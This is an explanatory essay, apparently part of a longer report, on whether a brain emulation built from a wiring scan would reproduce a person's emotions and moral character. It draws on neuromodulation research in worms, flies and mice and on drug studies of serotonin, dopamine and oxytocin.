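| Hypothalamus | Tumours of the hypothalamus; no close match | Rage or altered appetites; perhaps little basis for social feeling |
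| Arousal systems of the brainstem | Coma | No conduct at all unless builders replace the missing signals |

Patients with brain damage are an imperfect guide to flawed emulations, partly because a living brain adapts. After a stroke, surviving regions can take over some of the lost functions, and patients and their families find ways to manage what is still impaired. Doctors often examine people months or years later, when the remaining deficit reflects both the injury and the recovery. An emulation whose synapses do not change could not recover in this way, so it might do worse than a patient with the same damage. An emulation that learns could compensate, but it might also learn bad habits from its own faulty signals.

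A bigger difficulty is that modelling errors may not resemble injuries. A tumour or stroke usually destroys tissue in one place, but a wrong assumption about how synapses work could make every connection of a certain type 5% too strong throughout the brain. Drugs that act on a neuromodulator are a closer comparison. The error could also exaggerate a reaction instead of removing it. The copy might feel so guilty about the wallet that it could not pick one up again, or it might give its own savings to the old man. Checking a copy only for the symptoms of known brain diseases would miss faults like these.

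## Is a map of the brain's wiring enough to reproduce an emotion?

A scan could accurately record every neuron and synapse in a person's brain and still miss the chemicals that act on them. Brain injuries are a poor guide to the effects of that omission, but experiments on small animals are more useful. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, researchers can compare predictions from the complete wiring diagram with the activity of living neurons. In mice, they can change a circuit's chemistry and observe the effect on an emotional state.

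### One circuit can behave in several ways

In *From the Connectome to Brain Function* (2013), the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued that a wiring diagram is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a circuit. One of their main examples is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the muscles of a crab's stomach. Physiologists worked out its wiring long ago, but when they add different neuromodulators to the fluid around it, the same neurons produce different rhythms, and some cells switch from one rhythm to another.

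This is possible because neuromodulators work differently from fast transmitters. A fast transmitter such as glutamate crosses a synapse and changes the voltage of the receiving cell for a few thousandths of a second. A neuromodulator usually starts a chain of reactions inside the cell that changes how easily the cell fires, or how strong its synapses are, for seconds or minutes. The molecules can also drift to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. Their effect depends on each cell's receptors, so the same chemical can excite some neurons and quiet others. According to the review *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, serotonin can also have opposite effects on a worm's movement depending on where neurons release it.

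Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, used these chemical links to understand a circuit in flies. They mapped the neurons that respond to the hormones and neuromodulators behind pupal ecdysis, a fixed sequence of movements in a developing fly. The targets of the successive chemicals formed ordered layers of the network, which would not have been obvious from the synapses alone.

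If human circuits work similarly, the woman's connectome would contain the connections she uses when calm and those she uses when frightened, but not whatever determines which ones she uses at a given moment.

### The worm's signals do not follow its wiring

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the wiring predicts the signals that pass through it. The researchers bred worms in which a pulse of light could activate one chosen neuron while a microscope recorded calcium activity throughout the head. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron after another, every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. Signals passed from one neuron to the other in 1,310 of these pairs, by a strict statistical test.

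They then ran the same experiment on a computer model. The model took the strength of each connection from the connectome, used gene expression to estimate whether the connection excites or inhibits, and let signals travel along every path. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, so the wiring was informative. But across all pairs, the predictions fitted the measurements worse than guessing the average response every time (an R² below zero, where 1 is a perfect fit). Some neurons responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response.

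The model might have had the wrong connection strengths, so Randi and colleagues used a computer to find the best strength and sign for each existing connection, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor. They then tested 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. Signals in these worms matched the wiring diagram somewhat better, which suggests that part of the mismatch came from chemicals travelling outside the synapses.

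In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal passed reliably in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. These signals were about as fast as signals between other pairs. A neuropeptide can therefore pass on a message much as a synapse does, as well as alter a cell's responses over longer periods. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but when the researchers stimulated it, three types of neuron with no direct connection to it responded strongly. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and in the mutants their responses shrank or vanished.

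The experiment may exaggerate the mismatch between the worm's wiring and its neural signals. Randi and colleagues had to immobilise the worms, and the added genes made the strain sluggish even when free to move. Their computer model also relied on assumed time constants, and errors in those would make the wiring seem to predict the signals badly. Drifting peptides may matter less in a human brain, where they have much further to travel. But even without the model, many pairs of neurons that share a synapse showed no response, and signals from the neuron RID reached cells that it barely connects to.

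*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped the routes that neuropeptides could take through the whole worm. Two neurons counted as linked if the first expresses the gene for a peptide, the second expresses a receptor that the peptide activates in laboratory tests, and both send fibres through the same nerve bundle. Even with these restrictions, peptides link 34% of all possible pairs, while synapses link 2.5%. Only about 5% of the peptide links join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. The CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses, have many peptide links in both directions. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) found that monoamines, the family that includes serotonin and dopamine, also signal mainly outside the synaptic wiring.

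These maps show possible routes, but not how much of a chemical each neuron releases or when. So the 34% figure shows how many links a modeller would have to consider, not how much of the worm's signalling the connectome misses. The worm has roughly 150 genes for peptide receptors, and humans have about as many.

### Emotions outlast their triggers

*A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species* (2014), by David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs, lists four features by which researchers could recognise an emotion-like state in an animal that cannot describe its feelings. One is that the state outlasts its cause. A person who has been insulted may snap at a friend ten minutes later, whereas a blink ends almost as soon as the puff of air that caused it. The other features are that the state varies in intensity, is positive or negative, and carries over into new situations.

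In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience in humans and mice* (2025), Isaac Kauvar and colleagues directed puffs of air at the eyes of mice and of hospital patients who already had electrodes in their brains. In both species, a fast signal spread across the brain, followed by slower activity that outlasted the puff. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that causes a feeling of detachment at low doses, suppressed the slower activity and left the fast signal largely intact. On ketamine, the patients still blinked, but the puffs bothered them less.

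The drug presumably didn't change the patients' wiring, so the same connectome supported both the normal reaction and the muted one. But annoyance at a puff of air is very different from guilt. Ketamine also has many effects on the brain, so the change in persistent activity may not fully explain the muted reaction.

### A state of aggression in the mouse

The most detailed work on a persistent emotional state comes from Anderson's laboratory at Caltech and concerns a small part of the hypothalamus in mice. Dayu Lin and colleagues stimulated this region to make mice attack an inflated glove. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), Nair, Karigo and colleagues reanalysed recordings of its neurons in male mice facing an intruder. Few of the neurons were active specifically during attacks, even though stimulating the region causes attacks.

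Nair and colleagues therefore fitted a mathematical model that summarised the whole population's activity in seven or eight numbers and estimated how quickly each would fade after a disturbance. One had a time constant of over 100 seconds, much longer than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, its value averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted him to show dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. It also stayed high during the pauses between attacks, which lasted only about five seconds each.

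Mathematicians call this pattern a line attractor. The neural activity behaves like a ball in a long, almost level gully. The ball rolls back down if pushed up the side, but stays roughly where it is left if pushed along the floor. In the mouse, the position along the gully corresponds to the level of aggression. The floor slopes slightly, so the aggression gradually fades. When the researchers replaced one intruder with another, the activity briefly left the gully and then returned to almost the same point.

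The persistence also differed between mice, and those with a longer time constant spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77 in 14 animals). The time constant is the closest these studies come to measuring an individual's temper, and a copy of a particular mouse would need to reproduce it.

Recordings alone could not show that the region was producing the state, because it might have been following a slow signal from elsewhere in the brain. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by activating selected neurons with light. The mouse could not fight because their equipment required its head to stay fixed, so they had it watch other mice fighting. About 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow activity did so during both watching and fighting.

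After removing the other mice, the researchers activated five of these neurons for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses. Activity rose with each pulse and did not return to its starting level before the next, so it built up until it levelled off after the third pulse. Activating five neurons linked to a faster pattern caused no such build-up, and activity returned to its starting level. This is good evidence that the region can hold the state by itself. It does not show that the mice felt angry, and the stimulation did not visibly change their behaviour.

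Vinograd and colleagues also activated neurons one at a time and found that the slow ones tended to excite each other. In mice whose slow neurons excited each other more strongly, the activity faded more slowly (r² = 0.87 in eight animals). These mice were inbred and genetically identical, so the differences probably came from experience or from chemical changes to how their genes work. A standard mouse hypothalamus would not have reproduced them. It is still an inference that stronger mutual excitation makes a mouse more aggressive, because the aggression measurements came from different mice in an earlier study.

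### Why the state lasts

The activity of a single neuron usually fades in a fraction of a second, so something has to sustain a state that lasts a minute or more. One possibility is feedback. Suppose a group of neurons has activity x, which would fade over a time t if they had no effect on each other. Let w be the strength of their feedback, meaning the share of the lost activity that they restore by exciting each other. Then

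dx/dt = −x/t + wx/t = −(1 − w)x/t

and the activity fades with a time constant of

persistence = t / (1 − w)

After this time, about 37% of the activity is left. If t is 0.1 seconds and w is 0.99, this time is 10 seconds. If w is 0.98, it is 5 seconds, so an error of about 1% in the feedback would halve the duration of the copy's anger. If w were 1, the anger would never fade, and if w were above 1, it would grow until something else stopped it.

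Slow chemical signals make the circuit much less delicate. The table compares two circuits designed to hold a state for 100 seconds, one with feedback from fast synapses and the other with feedback from a chemical signal that takes 20 seconds to fade.

| Feedback signal | t | w needed for 100 s | Persistence if w is 1% too low | Persistence if w is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast synapses | 0.1 s | 0.999 | 9 s | Never fades |
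| Slow chemical | 20 s | 0.8 | 96 s | 104 s |

This is only an illustration, because it treats thousands of different neurons as one and leaves out the inhibition that would keep activity in a real circuit from growing out of control. But Vinograd and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more realistic network of spiking neurons. When the signals between neurons lasted about 20 seconds, the network could hold a state for as long as the mice did, roughly 50 to 200 seconds, over a wide range of connection densities. With fast glutamate signals, it could not do so at the connection density they had measured. The slow network also needed quick inhibition to match that density. They chose 20 seconds because it worked in the model, and nobody measured it in the mice.

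An emulation that includes the slow chemistry could therefore tolerate small errors in its synapses. If its builders left the chemistry out, they might strengthen the fast feedback to make the emotion last, but then a 1% error could make the copy calm down within seconds or stay enraged permanently.

### Removing the chemical signal

*A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the mice's aggressive state depends on slow chemistry. The researchers used gene editing to disrupt the receptors for two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin, in the aggression neurons of adult mice. The mice attacked less, the persistent activity weakened and the line attractor disappeared. Yet the neurons' overall activity fell only slightly, and they still responded differently to males and females and to different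 behaviours. In Caltech's *decoding aggression and arousal in the brain*, George Mountoufaris says that the mice were still aggressive but "fought with less vigor".

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that wiring is not enough to reproduce an emotion. The researchers altered receptors in adults whose circuits had already developed, so the connections between neurons probably changed little. Under an electron microscope, an edited brain might have looked the same as an ordinary one. A team that checked an emulation by comparing only average activity, or responses to particular stimuli, could easily approve a copy that had lost its capacity to stay angry.

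Neuropeptides can also shorten a state. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* describes worms that keep moving fast after a shock ends, a response that neuropeptides shorten. Most mutants lacking dopamine, serotonin or related chemicals behaved much like ordinary worms. A copy without neuropeptides might therefore get over some emotions too quickly and others too slowly, and lengthening all its reactions would not correct both.

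The timing of a scan could also matter. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a line attractor in female mice that tracks sexual receptivity and comes and goes with the oestrus cycle over several days. Hormones can alter synapses, so this may partly be a change in wiring. Either way, a copy made on one day could lack a state the animal would have had a few days later, unless the emulation reproduced the hormonal cycle.

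It is uncertain how much of this applies to human emotions. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such states may contribute to emotional feelings in humans, which is a reasonable conjecture. A line attractor by itself is not an emotion, since neuroscientists also use line attractors to explain how the brain keeps track of eye position. A state like the mouse's also couldn't explain why the woman with the wallet still felt guilty two days later, because with a time constant of 100 seconds, less than 1% of the activity would remain after eight minutes. Her guilt must have come back whenever she remembered the old man, so a copy would need her memories as well as the circuits that turn them into feeling.

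### What the fly models can do

Emulations built mainly from wiring are a good test of how much a connectome can reproduce. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and the predicted transmitter determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity reached the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis to feed. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions about which neurons take part. The model also reproduced the circuit flies use to clean their antennae.

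This result is impressive for a model without neuromodulation or spontaneous activity. However, extending the proboscis towards sugar is a rapid response to a stimulus, and wiring should be most informative about responses of that kind. The model cannot represent whether the fly is hungry, though hunger strongly affects how a real fly responds to sugar.

Eon Systems has not released all the work behind its 2026 demonstration of a simulated fly, which makes the demonstration harder to assess. A simulated fly can look lifelike because programmers wrote its walking routine, so outside researchers would need to see how much of the movement came from the brain model. Even if the model fully reproduced walking or feeding, we would learn little about emotion from it.

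Newer work on worms has similar limits. In December 2025, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* presented a simulation of the neurons that choose between forward and backward movement. The researchers stimulated the simulated neurons one by one and compared the results with Randi and colleagues' measurements. Without stimulation, the network settled into a state that favoured forward movement. This is a lasting state of a sort, but it is a bias in movement with none of the other features of an emotion.

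None of these models has demonstrated an emotion-like state. This is not surprising, since brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. The lack of a demonstration also doesn't prove that wiring is insufficient, because nobody seems to have tested the models for emotion.

Research on aggression in female flies suggests how to run such a test. According to *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* (2025), stimulating a type of neuron called aIPg leaves a fly in a hidden aggressive state for minutes afterwards. Stimulating a second type, pC1d, produces aggression only while the stimulation lasts, unless the researchers stimulate a third type, pC1e, at the same time.

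When the researchers recorded from the aIPg and pC1d neurons, neither type stayed active after stimulation. They concluded that something further along the circuit, not yet identified, probably holds the state. The wiring diagram alone would have suggested that these neurons hold it, because the aIPg neurons have strong connections to each other and two-way connections with the other two types, forming a feedback loop that could plausibly sustain a state.

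Researchers could therefore test an emulation of a female fly by activating its aIPg neurons, stopping, waiting a minute, and then introducing another fly. The emulation should attack more readily than usual. Present models would probably fail this test because their neurons settle in a fraction of a second and they have no slow chemical signals. If a model based on wiring alone passed, and also responded normally when researchers stimulated pC1d instead, that would be a serious argument against the need for chemical detail, at least in flies.

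### What a scan would need besides wiring

The worm and mouse studies suggest several measurements that an emulation would need in addition to a connectome.

| Measurement | Why it matters for emotion | Methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and strength of each synapse | The same wiring can spread activity or suppress it | Expansion microscopy with molecular labels; stimulating single neurons and recording the others | Stimulating every neuron in turn is impractical in a human brain |
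| Neuromodulators and receptors in each cell | They determine which cells a chemical can affect, and how | Gene expression in single cells; protein labels in preserved tissue | Gene expression does not show how much a cell releases |
| Release of neuromodulators over time | Their levels help to select among the behaviours a circuit can produce | Fluorescent sensors in living animals | Coverage is still sparse |
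| Duration of slow signals | It affects how long an emotion lasts | Repeated stimulation, as in the mouse hypothalamus | Requires access to living neurons |
| Hormonal state | Some emotional states come and go with it | Repeated blood tests | A single test misses cycles |

In principle, a preserved brain could supply most of the first two, and expansion microscopy is the most promising method. The timing of chemical signals has to be measured in living brains. The methods that worked in worms and mice rely on genetic modification and on delivering light to individual neurons, which nobody could do throughout a human brain.

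Builders could instead measure how long typical signals last in animals or in samples of human tissue, and use those values for every copy. That might give a copy normal human emotions, but it would be less likely to reproduce one person's temper, given how much genetically identical mice differed. It would help to record a volunteer's own reactions before death, using experiments like Kauvar's to see how long the person's brain responds to something unpleasant. Builders could then adjust the copy until its response lasted as long. Positron emission tomography, a scanning method that uses radioactive tracers, can estimate the density of some receptors in a living person. But it averages over several millimetres of tissue, so it could show that someone has unusually few serotonin receptors in a region, but not which neurons lack them.

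## How far could small chemical errors change a person's moral character?

If builders gave every copy typical chemical values, some of those values would be wrong for a particular person, and each error would recur at every synapse that used the value. In *Faithful simulation*, the AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) imagined asking a powerful AI to scan a person and run them as a computer model. He feared that a tiny but consistent error in how the AI modelled serotonin might turn the person into a psychopath.

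Yudkowsky offered this as an example and gave no evidence that serotonin has such an effect. Drug studies can partly test the idea, because a drug also changes a chemical signal throughout the brain.

### Errors that point the same way

Like Sandberg and Bostrom, Yudkowsky thinks that chaos rules out an exact match between copy and original. Some deviations must therefore be acceptable, but it is hard to say which. He calls a copy adequate if using it in place of the original would give nearly the same expected value. Whether it would depends on what people value about a brain. For example, nobody would mind if the copy's total number of synaptic events were odd and the original's were even.

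Yudkowsky hopes for a stricter standard, which he calls faithful simulation, that would avoid the need to list everything people do mind about. The copy's neurons and synapses would have to behave enough like the originals to rule out any harmful serotonin error, even if the standard also ruled out many harmless differences. He would prefer to apply it to small pieces of brain, up to perhaps two interacting cortical columns (narrow blocks of cortex that run from its surface to its base). Part of his reason is ethical, since an AI that tested its methods by running millions of hypothetical whole brains for ten seconds each might be creating millions of people and then killing them.

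But he also sees how checks on small pieces could fail. Suppose the builders accept any change to a neuron that has no more effect than one extra phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material. Heat alone causes disturbances of that size. Heat pushes neurons in all directions, though, while the copy's errors might all push towards the same large-scale change, such as more serotonin everywhere. Every neuron would pass the check and the brain as a whole could still be wrong. (In a comment, Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, suggested starting instead from whether a capable examiner could tell the copy's behaviour from the original's.)

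### How errors add up

Suppose a group of cells receives serotonin through N = 10,000 synapses, and the model gets the strength of each one wrong by a typical amount σ = 10%. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, they mostly cancel, and the typical error in the average strength is

σ/√N = 10%/√10,000 = 0.1%

Now add an error b = 2% that all the synapses share. Averaging does nothing to remove it:

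√(b² + σ²/N) = √((2%)² + (0.1%)²) ≈ 2%

At any one synapse, the shared error is a fifth as large as the random error, but it shifts the average across synapses 20 times as much.

Independence is a strong assumption. Builders would probably use the same stains, tracing software and equations for all synapses of a given type, so their errors would tend to resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between the errors at any two synapses, the typical error in the average becomes

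σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ as low as 0.01, this is 1%, and adding more synapses would hardly reduce it.

The calculation also assumes that cells only add up their inputs, but real circuits can also have feedback. A circuit that excites itself with strength w, as in the earlier model of persistent anger, responds to a steady input s with activity s/(1 − w), which rises steeply as w approaches 1. In other circuits, the output suppresses the input. If such a circuit amplifies its input by g and the suppression has strength k, the response is gs/(1 + gk), which barely changes with g when gk is large. The table uses w = 0.9 and gk = 9.

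| Error at the synapses | How the circuit works | Error in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% | Adds up its inputs | 0.1% |
| 10%, with a correlation of 0.01 | Adds up its inputs | 1% |
| Independent, 10% | Adds up the squares of its inputs | 1% too high |
| Shared, 2% | Adds up its inputs | 2% |
| Shared, 2% too strong | Excites itself | 22% too high |
| Shared, 2% too strong | Limits itself | 0.2% too high |

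So the same 2% error could grow elevenfold or shrink to a tenth of its size. Nobody knows which kind of circuit dominates in guilt or pity, which may well involve a mixture. Even independent errors can leave a bias if a circuit responds more to an increase than to an equal decrease, as in the third row.

The builders could find a shared error fairly easily by averaging over many synapses. They couldn't detect a 2% bias from one synapse, because individual errors are around 10%. If they knew the true strengths of 400 synapses and averaged the emulation's errors on them, they would know the bias to within about half a percentage point. An error that strengthens the synapses behind temptation by 2% and weakens those behind guilt by 2% would be harder to find, because it could average out to zero over the whole brain. The builders would have to know which synapses to group together, which weakens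 the hope of copying a brain without understanding it.

It also complicates Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that a copy's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. A living person's serotonin varies by far more than 2% in a day, since the neurons that release it fire steadily during waking and almost stop during dreaming sleep. But those changes are temporary, whereas the copy's error would be present every time it found a wallet.

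### Serotonin and the price of a shock

Citalopram is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin after neurons release it. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave it to healthy volunteers (24, according to NEJM Clinician). On other occasions the same people took a placebo or atomoxetine, which acts on noradrenaline. Citalopram made them less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley.

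*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) contrasts this with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which shifts moral judgments the other way. Citalopram also made people accept more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, whereas patients with ventromedial damage accept fewer. Nearly all of the drug's effect on responses to the dilemmas came from volunteers who scored high on empathy.

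These judgements were about imaginary cases, and *Normal Human Variation*, a philosophical paper, warns against reading too much into them because the dilemmas involve innocent victims and often have no agreed answer. Chemicals other than serotonin also affect these judgements. *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* tested 40 people, giving each either a placebo or 40 milligrams of propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline. Propranolol shifted judgements in the same direction as citalopram. If a copy became more reluctant than its original to push the man, its builders would not know which chemical they had got wrong.

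In a later experiment, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*) gave 89 healthy people either 30 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo. Each person made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The person choosing always got the money, but in half of the choices a stranger in another room would get the shocks. The shocks were mildly painful, and at the end a computer picked one choice and carried it out.

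The researchers summarised each person's choices with a number κ, between 0 and 1, for how heavily pain counted against profit. If we leave out their correction for loss aversion, a person finds two options equally good when

(1 − κ) × extra money = κ × extra shocks

so the lowest price they will accept per shock is κ/(1 − κ). Someone with κ = 0 would inflict any number of shocks for a penny.

On placebo, the average price was 35 pence for a shock to oneself and 44 pence for a shock to the stranger. On citalopram, the prices were 60 and 73 pence, and people chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger over the whole experiment. The drug did not change how much pain they could tolerate. The published statistics imply that κ for the stranger changed by roughly half a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to about the 68th percentile. A spouse might notice such a change, but the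 person would still be well within the ordinary human range.

In a parallel experiment, 86 other people took either a placebo or 150 milligrams of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Those on levodopa no longer cared significantly more about the stranger's pain than about their own, and on average they chose ten more shocks for the stranger than people on placebo. This finding is weaker because it only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and a direct test of whether the two drugs differed in this respect was not significant (p = 0.15).

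If these results are right, a copy that released slightly too much serotonin would be more reluctant to hurt people. Releasing too little would be more worrying. In the experiments that Siegel and Crockett review, volunteers with temporarily lowered serotonin cooperated less and rejected unfair offers more often. They also cite a meta-analysis of 175 samples, with more than 6,500 participants, in which people with lower serotonin function tended to be more aggressive. But the correlation was only about −0.12, so serotonin would account for just 1–2% of the differences in aggression between people.

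### Dopamine drugs and temptation

The most serious changes in conduct come from drugs for Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Dopamine agonists imitate dopamine at its receptors and help patients move. They also lead some patients to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, problems that doctors call impulse-control disorders.

*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010) reports a study of 3,090 patients, whose interviewers didn't know what medication they took. About 17% of patients on an agonist had at least one of the four disorders, compared with 7% of the others, according to MDedge's report of the results at a conference. Patients on an agonist had 2.7 times the odds of having at least one disorder and more than twice the odds of having each one. Those on pramipexole, one of the main agonists, took an average daily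 dose equivalent to about 300 milligrams of levodopa.

NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that doctors had not assigned these patients to treatments at random and that the agonist's manufacturer supported the study. But newer research without industry involvement also links agonists to impulse control disorders. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found such problems in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not taking them. The Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* found that the risk rose with the dose. Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie (2013) report in *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease* that the behaviour also tends to stop when doctors withdraw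 or reduce the drug. Together, these findings make it very likely that the drugs cause much of the problem.

An emulation whose dopamine receptors responded too strongly might therefore be less able to resist temptation. A copy of the woman with the wallet might keep the money, gamble it away and feel terrible about it. She could still care about the old man, but she would have lost her moral equilibrium, because concern and guilt would no longer restrain her.

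Most patients on agonists have no such disorder. In the Spanish study, patients who did were more likely to have had impulse problems before or to have an impulsive personality. The citalopram results also varied with participants' empathy. So an error that made no difference to one person's copy could seriously change another's, and the builders would have to test each copy separately.

### Results that did not hold up

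If serotonin strongly controlled violence, an SSRI should reduce violent crime. *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 630 impulsive men in Australia, each with at least two convictions for violence. Half received 100 milligrams of the SSRI sertraline a day for a year, and half received a placebo. Within the year, 22.6% of the sertraline group and 22.5% of the placebo group were convicted of a new violent offence.

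The trial is less decisive than these nearly identical figures suggest, because only 204 men were still taking part after 12 months. The uncertainty range runs from a 25% reduction in risk to a 34% increase. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, fewer men in the sertraline group had committed domestic violence offences within two years (28.2% against 35.7%), but a new trial would need to confirm this. Nobody has shown that changing serotonin greatly affects whether violent men reoffend.

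Findings about oxytocin have been harder to replicate. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who sniffed oxytocin trusted a stranger with more money. In their game, an investor chose how much to send, the experimenters tripled it, and the stranger decided how much to return. The result became famous, and some writers called oxytocin a moral molecule. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* describes the research that followed. In 2015, Gideon Nave and colleagues noted six failed replications and concluded that the combined evidence did not reliably link oxytocin to trust. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including the senior researcher from the original experiment, then ran a large replication with a plan registered in advance. In 2020 they reported that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

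*Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result with another test, in which participants put confidential information about themselves in an envelope and could seal it or leave it open. An earlier experiment with this test had found one of the largest effects of oxytocin on any behaviour. Two new attempts found no effect, and they ruled out a large one but not a small one.

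A newer study did find an effect on guilt itself. In *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave nasal sprays to 180 young adults and analysed the results of 162. People given 24 international units of oxytocin said they would feel more guilt and shame if they had deliberately harmed someone, and they approved less often of direct harm for a greater good. Each effect was a little over half a standard deviation. Vasopressin, a closely related peptide, had no such effect.

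An emulation of the woman with the wallet would need this measurement more than any other. But the participants rated guilt about cartoon scenes and had not wronged anyone, and each group had fewer than 60 people. After what happened with trust, it would be unwise to rely on the finding until someone else repeats it. Although they concern aggression in mice, the experiments in the previous section are better evidence that oxytocin receptors matter to an emotional state, because the researchers altered the receptors directly.

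Tens of millions of people take SSRIs, many of them for years. If ordinary doses often made people cruel or dishonest, doctors would probably have noticed. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody seems to have systematically tracked long-term patients' moral dispositions. Depression also changes how people treat others, so a patient on medication may be closer to their usual self than they were without it.

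Emotions may change more than values do. In a 2017 survey by Guy Goodwin and colleagues, 46% of depressed patients on antidepressants said their emotions felt blunted, although depression can also cause this. Studies of healthy people avoid that problem. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* compared 32 people who took 20 milligrams of escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, for at least three weeks with 34 on placebo. The drug made people's choices depend less on reward and punishment. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* reports that people on the drug also learned less from punishment. That result comes from laboratory games, and whether the drug also makes people learn less from guilt is unknown.

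### How a living brain corrects a chemical disturbance

A brain's response to a drug changes over time because neurons adjust to it. Serotonin neurons have receptors for their own serotonin, called autoreceptors. When a first dose of an SSRI raises the serotonin around these neurons, the autoreceptors slow the neurons' firing. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* notes that a single dose can therefore lower serotonin in the areas these neurons supply, so it is uncertain whether the volunteers in the citalopram experiments had more serotonin there. Over the next few weeks, the autoreceptors become less sensitive and the firing recovers. The cells that receive serotonin can also adjust, by removing receptors from their surface when there is too much serotonin and adding them when there is too little.

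Neurons also regulate how often they fire. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues blocked inhibition in cultured cells from rat cortex. The cells fired much faster at first, but within two days they had weakened their excitatory synapses and were firing at close to the original rate.

A simple model shows how this can cancel a modelling error. Let a cell fire at rate r = abs, where s is the incoming signal, b is an error that multiplies it, and a is a sensitivity that the cell can adjust. The cell has a target rate r₀ and changes its sensitivity slowly, over a time set by τ:

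da/dt = (r₀ − r)/τ

The sensitivity, a, stops changing only when the firing rate r equals its target r₀. If the signal is 2% too strong (b = 1.02), a falls by about 2% and the firing rate returns to normal. But if the builders set the target 2% too high, the copy's firing rate would move steadily to the wrong value and stay there, even if every synapse had been right at the start.

A copy has this protection only if its builders model the adjustment. A frozen emulation, whose synapses and sensitivities do not change, would keep the full error for as long as it ran. Single-dose experiments are probably the better guide to such a copy, since they test people before the brain has had weeks to adapt, while long-term patients are a better guide to a copy that adjusts.

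Even in a living brain, this protection is limited, because a cell that restores its average firing rate does not necessarily restore its pattern of firing, and the pattern may be what matters for guilt. Adjustment failed to help the Parkinson's patients, for example. Binck and colleagues followed 156 patients for two years, and impulse-control problems became more common among those on dopamine agonists.

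### How large an error would matter?

The drugs in these studies cause far larger disturbances than the one Yudkowsky imagined. In 2004, Jeffrey Meyer and colleagues found in brain scans that ordinary daily doses of SSRIs block about 80% of the transporters that remove serotonin, at least in the striatum. If the effect on moral choices were proportional to the disturbance, a 2% error would have about a fortieth of the drug's effect. The amount of money the copy would demand to shock a stranger would change by less than a penny. Even if feedback multiplied the error elevenfold, as in the self-exciting circuit, κ would move by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

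This estimate is rough, and it is a guess that the effect is proportional to the size of the chemical error. Nobody has tested how a 2% change in serotonin affects moral choices, and an experiment would need an enormous number of participants to detect the expected effect. A small shared error would be more dangerous in a circuit close to a tipping point, such as one that sustains anger by fast feedback alone.

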